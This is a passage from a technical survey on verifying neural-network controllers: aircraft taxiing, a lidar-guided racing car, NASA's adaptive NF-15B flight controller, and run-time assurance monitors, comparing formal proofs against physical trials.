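Katz and colleagues then divided the range of positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification tool computed bounds on the steering angle that hold for every state in the cell and every image the generator can produce there. They used these bounds to list the cells that the aircraft could reach one step later. A starting cell is safe if no sequence of steps from it takes the aircraft off the runway.

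They proved two properties for the generated images. An aircraft that starts within 10 metres of the runway centreline stays on the runway if its initial heading error is reasonably small. If that error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft also reaches a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and never leaves it. The second proof covers unlimited time because the computed set of cells eventually stops changing.

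The analysis was inconclusive for some starts near the edge of the runway. At least some of these starts lead to real failures that a better camera wouldn't prevent. An aircraft 9 metres from the centreline and pointing 20 degrees outwards would drift another 1.4 metres before the steering rule straightened it, even with exact estimates.

### What the generator leaves out

A real camera image differs from a generated one because the simulator only approximates a real runway, the first generator approximates the simulator, and the smaller network approximates the first generator. Katz and colleagues also narrowed the range of the extra numbers from ±1 to ±0.8, because they had found flawed images near the ends of the range during initial verification. They report that this change, which removes 36% of the combinations, barely affected how well the generator matches the training images.

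They measured that match by calculating the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. A distance of 1 corresponds to one pixel changing from white to black. The measure showed that a rival generator had failed to learn parts of the centreline. But it uses only simulated images from the training set, so it can't detect weather conditions or times of day missing from that set. The proof also doesn't cover a training image that is only close to a generated one, because the network might respond differently to it. Katz and colleagues suggest adding noise to the generated images in future work, which would cover such images.

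The requirement is also looser than the one Boeing set. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), which describes 30-second simulator tests of TaxiNet, Boeing's main requirement is to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) uses a limit of 2 metres for a similar task. The aircraft settles where the steering rule gives zero, so a constant error of one degree in the estimated heading shifts its path by 0.44/0.74, or about 0.6 metres. An error of 2.6 degrees is therefore enough to break the 1.5-metre limit, but pushing the aircraft off the runway takes about 17 degrees.

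### Why faster steering is harder to verify

The original analysis assumes that the controller updates the steering once a second. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) varied this rate and then developed a method for steering that is updated continuously. The table shows how much of the state space they could verify as safe.

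| Steering updates | Share verified |
|---|---|
| 1 per second | 90% |
| 2 per second | 89% |
| 10 per second | 76% |
| 100 per second | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |
| Continuous, with wider error bounds | 83% |

More frequent steering normally improves control, so the 0% result is unlikely to reflect the aircraft's behaviour. It is explained by the size of the cells, which are each 0.17 metres wide. In a hundredth of a second, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees outwards moves sideways by less than 0.01 metres, so it enters the next cell only if it was already near the boundary. But the method records only which cells the aircraft could occupy. At the next update, it has to treat every position in the new cell as possible, including the far edge, where the aircraft could cross another boundary. The computed position can therefore move one cell per update, or 17 metres per second, about 20 times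 the aircraft's real sideways speed.

For continuous steering, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues replaced the network in each cell with a linear formula plus a range of error. CORA could then follow the continuous motion for a whole time step before the method returned to cells. The result is a proof only if the network's output always stays within that range. They tried to confirm this with two verification tools, but for about 80% of the cells the tools found neither a proof nor a counterexample, even with a 12-hour time limit for one of them. In a few cells, the tools found outputs about 5% beyond the range. Widening the ranges by 10% reduced the verified share only from 84% to 83%, but for most cells the ranges are still based on sampling. The 1 Hz result of Katz and colleagues is stronger in this respect, because a verification tool computed its steering bounds.

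### A limit on errors instead of a model of images

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, don't model images at all. They assume that the estimated position and heading can be wrong by up to fixed amounts, and that the errors are always the worst ones possible. For each starting state, their method calculates

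V = the smallest value of 10 − |p|, over all permitted errors and all times up to 20 seconds

If V is positive, no permitted errors can make the aircraft leave the runway in that time. The calculation took at most two seconds on a graphics processor for a grid with 101 points in each of three dimensions.

The steering rule is the same as before, with angles in radians. Lin and colleagues set the error limits using the network's errors on simulated test images. An aircraft that starts on the centreline is safe with limits that cover 99.68% of the observed errors, but not with limits that cover 99.7%.

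The steering rule indicates how large these errors are. If the position estimate is always wrong by *a* metres and the heading estimate by *b* degrees in the same direction, the aircraft settles *a* + 0.6*b* metres from the centreline. Constant errors are close to the worst case for this rule, so the error limits at 99.7% coverage must make *a* + 0.6*b* roughly 10 metres. The network's estimate of where the aircraft is therefore seems to be badly wrong for about three test images in a thousand.

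This doesn't mean the aircraft would leave the runway in 0.3% of runs. For that to happen, the errors would have to stay near their limits, in the same direction, for much of the 20 seconds, and one bad image affects the steering only until the next update. The proof at 99.68% also doesn't cover runs in which even one error exceeds the limits.

Lin and colleagues also found steering rules that remain safe at 99.7% coverage. A rule that reacts too strongly to position overcorrects when the network's position estimate is wrong, and a rule that reacts too strongly to heading lets the aircraft drift while it appears aligned. An engineer could therefore make the system safer by changing two constants in the steering rule, without retraining the network.

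An error limit is also easier to check than an image generator. Engineers could drive an aircraft along a real runway, measure its position independently and compare it with the network's estimates. However, the method allows any sequence of errors within the limits, including many that the camera would never cause.

### A racing car with lidar

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) tested a verified controller on a physical vehicle, a small racing car that drives at up to about 2.4 m/s through hallways with right-angle turns. The car's lidar measures distances along up to 1,081 rays. Ten times a second, a neural network takes some of these distances as input and sets the steering angle.

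A lidar is easier to model than a camera because geometry determines the readings. If a wall is d metres away and a ray meets it at an angle γ from the perpendicular, the reading is

d / cos γ

Two features of this formula make verification difficult. At shallow angles, the reading is very sensitive to the car's heading. With a wall 1 metre away, turning the car by one degree changes the reading by less than a millimetre when the ray starts perpendicular to the wall, but by 27 centimetres when γ goes from 75 to 76 degrees. Near a corner, a small change in the car's position can also make a ray hit a different wall, so the tool has to analyse each possibility separately.

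Ivanov and colleagues trained networks with two reinforcement learning methods, DDPG and TD3. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons. The reward penalised large steering angles outside the turns, partly to make the networks easier to verify. Starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range across the hallway, the car had to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds.

The researchers used Verisig, one of the three tools in the first ARCH competition, and split the starting range into pieces between 0.5 and 0.1 centimetres wide. Verisig verified 7 of the 12 networks that read 21 rays. Each network took an estimated 42 to 115 hours of processor time, based on the average time per piece multiplied by the number of pieces, though an 80-core computer could analyse many pieces at once. One network with 41 rays took about two weeks of processor time, and the analysis didn't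 finish for two of its 100 pieces. Neither of the networks with 61 rays could be verified. Analysing the neural network took only about 10% of the time, and most of the rest went on the car and its lidar.

### How the same networks drove

Ivanov and colleagues then ran all twelve 21-ray networks on the physical car, ten times each in two versions of the hallway. They covered most of the reflective surfaces in one version and left the other unchanged. They counted a run as safe if the car didn't hit a wall, which is less strict than requiring it to stay 0.3 metres away.

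| Network | Verified? | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 1 | Yes | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 2 | Yes | 9 | 2 |
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 3 | No | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 1 | No | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 2 | No | 7 | 4 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 3 | No | 9 | 0 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 1 | Yes | 8 | 9 |
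| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 2 | Yes | 10 | 9 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 3 | Yes | 10 | 9 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 1 | Yes | 9 | 9 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 2 | Yes | 9 | 9 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 3 | Tool crashed | 9 | 9 |

One verified network crashed in every run in the uncovered hallway. The proof was still correct for the model, but the model assumes that every ray returns the distance to a wall. When a ray hits a reflective surface, it may not come back, and the lidar then reports open space. Ivanov and colleagues trace the crashes in both hallways to such faults, as they couldn't remove every reflection from the covered one. They don't attribute any crash to the equations for the car's motion.

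In the uncovered hallway, the TD3 networks were safe in 54 of 60 runs and the DDPG networks in 22 of 60. The missing rays triggered the crashes, but both groups faced the same reflections, so whether the car could recover also depended on the network.

In the trials by Ivanov and colleagues, the training method predicted safe driving much better than verification did. With the surfaces covered, the seven verified networks were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91%) and the other five in 45 of 50 (90%). Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe driving under these conditions, but their results don't support this if it means that verified networks drove more safely than the others. In the uncovered hallway, the two verified DDPG networks did worse than the four unverified ones, with 2 safe runs out of 20 against 20 out of 40.

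A better sensor model might have predicted it too. When Ivanov and colleagues removed five rays near the corner in simulation, the first DDPG network in the table was safe in 24% of runs and the fifth in 51%. Two of the TD3 networks were safe in 75% and 83%. This matches the results on the car, where the two DDPG networks had 0 and 4 safe runs and the TD3 networks had 9 each. But the researchers found the fault by driving, and only then added it to the simulation. They also tried and failed to train a network that could cope with missing rays.

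A real pendulum tolerates errors better. In *Virtual Reinforcement Learning for Balancing an Inverted Pendulum in Real Time*, Bates (2021) trained a network with one hidden layer in simulation and used it to balance a physical pendulum on a cart. The network kept the pole balanced despite sensor noise, model errors and play in the motor, and recovered from a light tap on the pole. Bates relied on simulation to prepare the controller and gave no formal proof. Feedback can correct small model errors, as the mismatch bound for contracting loops showed, but it can't compensate for a sensor that reports open space where there is a wall.

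### A network that learns in flight

NASA flew neural networks in a crewed aircraft long before most of the benchmarks existed. Its Intelligent Flight Control System project used a modified F-15 fighter, the NF-15B, to test whether a network could help a pilot control a damaged aircraft. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, reports that in 2006 the network learned in real time during flight while the flight control system simulated failures. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes describe one of these failures, a frozen stabilator (a movable tail surface), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*. Bosworth describes another, an abrupt change in the aircraft's stability, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*.

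The tools in the ARCH competition couldn't have verified this controller because they only handle networks whose adjustable numbers are fixed. This network's numbers change during the flight, so they are part of the state. If the pendulum's network learned in the same way, the closed loop would have 753 state variables instead of two.

Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, describe the methods NASA was considering for such controllers. Mathematical stability analysis can show that the error eventually stays within some limit, but it doesn't give the limit or the time needed to reach it. They therefore gave simulation a major role, from simple models on a desktop computer to tests with the real flight computer and the aircraft on the ground. They also describe two search tools in development. One scores each simulation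 by how badly it breaks the requirements, and the other changes the conditions in the direction that reduces stability fastest. Both tools resemble later falsification methods. NASA planned to run the software on a ground test bench before flying it in a limited range of conditions.

In *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet (2010) later found a serious fault in a related controller, a 2001 research model that may not have been the software that flew. They varied 11 settings, each divided into five ranges. Testing every combination would have taken almost 49 million simulations, so they chose 487 that covered every combination of ranges for any three settings. In slightly more than half of the runs, an output became "not a number", the value a computer gives when a calculation has no valid result.

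One setting of the roll controller made this much more likely. When the researchers removed the neural networks and repeated the 487 runs, the problem disappeared. They also tried a model checker, a program that explores a system's possible states step by step, but it ran out of memory on the full simulation. So they recorded the inputs to the roll network just before a failure and gave the model checker only that network. It traced the fault to an exponential function whose input had no upper limit, and adding a limit fixed the fault.

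The exponential of any real number is finite, so a proof about the network as a mathematical function could miss this fault. On a computer, the exponential overflows for large inputs (above about 709 in double precision), and later calculations can turn the overflow into "not a number". Thompson and colleagues found the fault by simulating the model and then checking the generated code. They warn that it could have been fatal on an aircraft.

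### Trials with a backup

The NF-15B had a conventional mode as a safeguard. Bosworth writes in *F-15 IFCS* that Boeing supplied this mode as well as the research mode. Jacklin and colleagues argue that a non-adaptive program should supervise any controller that learns.

Engineers now call a common form of this *run-time assurance*. A monitor watches the system while it operates, and a trusted backup takes over if the learned controller seems likely to break a requirement. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites two examples by Cofer and others, a 2020 application to learning-based aircraft taxiing and a flight test of a collision avoidance network.

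Reachability can also help during operation. *Neural Network Verification in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* (Johnson, 2024) describes monitors that repeatedly compute where a vehicle could soon go. For a simulated underwater vehicle, the monitor computes one set of future positions for normal operation and another for a damaged thruster. This is easier than verifying the controller in advance because the monitor measures the controller's effect on the vehicle and doesn't have to analyse the network. The monitor still needs accurate sensors and an adequate model of the vehicle.

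A successful trial with a backup present is evidence about the whole system. If the monitor never intervened, the network handled those conditions on its own, but frequent interventions may mean that the aircraft stayed safe despite the network. A trial report should therefore state how often the backup took over and why.

Learned controllers have also flown on satellites, one example being the University of Würzburg's attitude controller. Its task resembles the attitude control problem in the ARCH competition, but the proofs for that benchmark concern a different network and don't apply to the satellite's controller.

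A physical trial includes effects nobody thought to model, such as the reflections in the hallway, but it covers only the conditions in which it takes place. If Ivanov and colleagues had driven only in the covered hallway, the DDPG and TD3 networks would have looked about equally safe, with 54 and 55 safe runs out of 60. The number of runs also matters, since even ten safe runs out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence.
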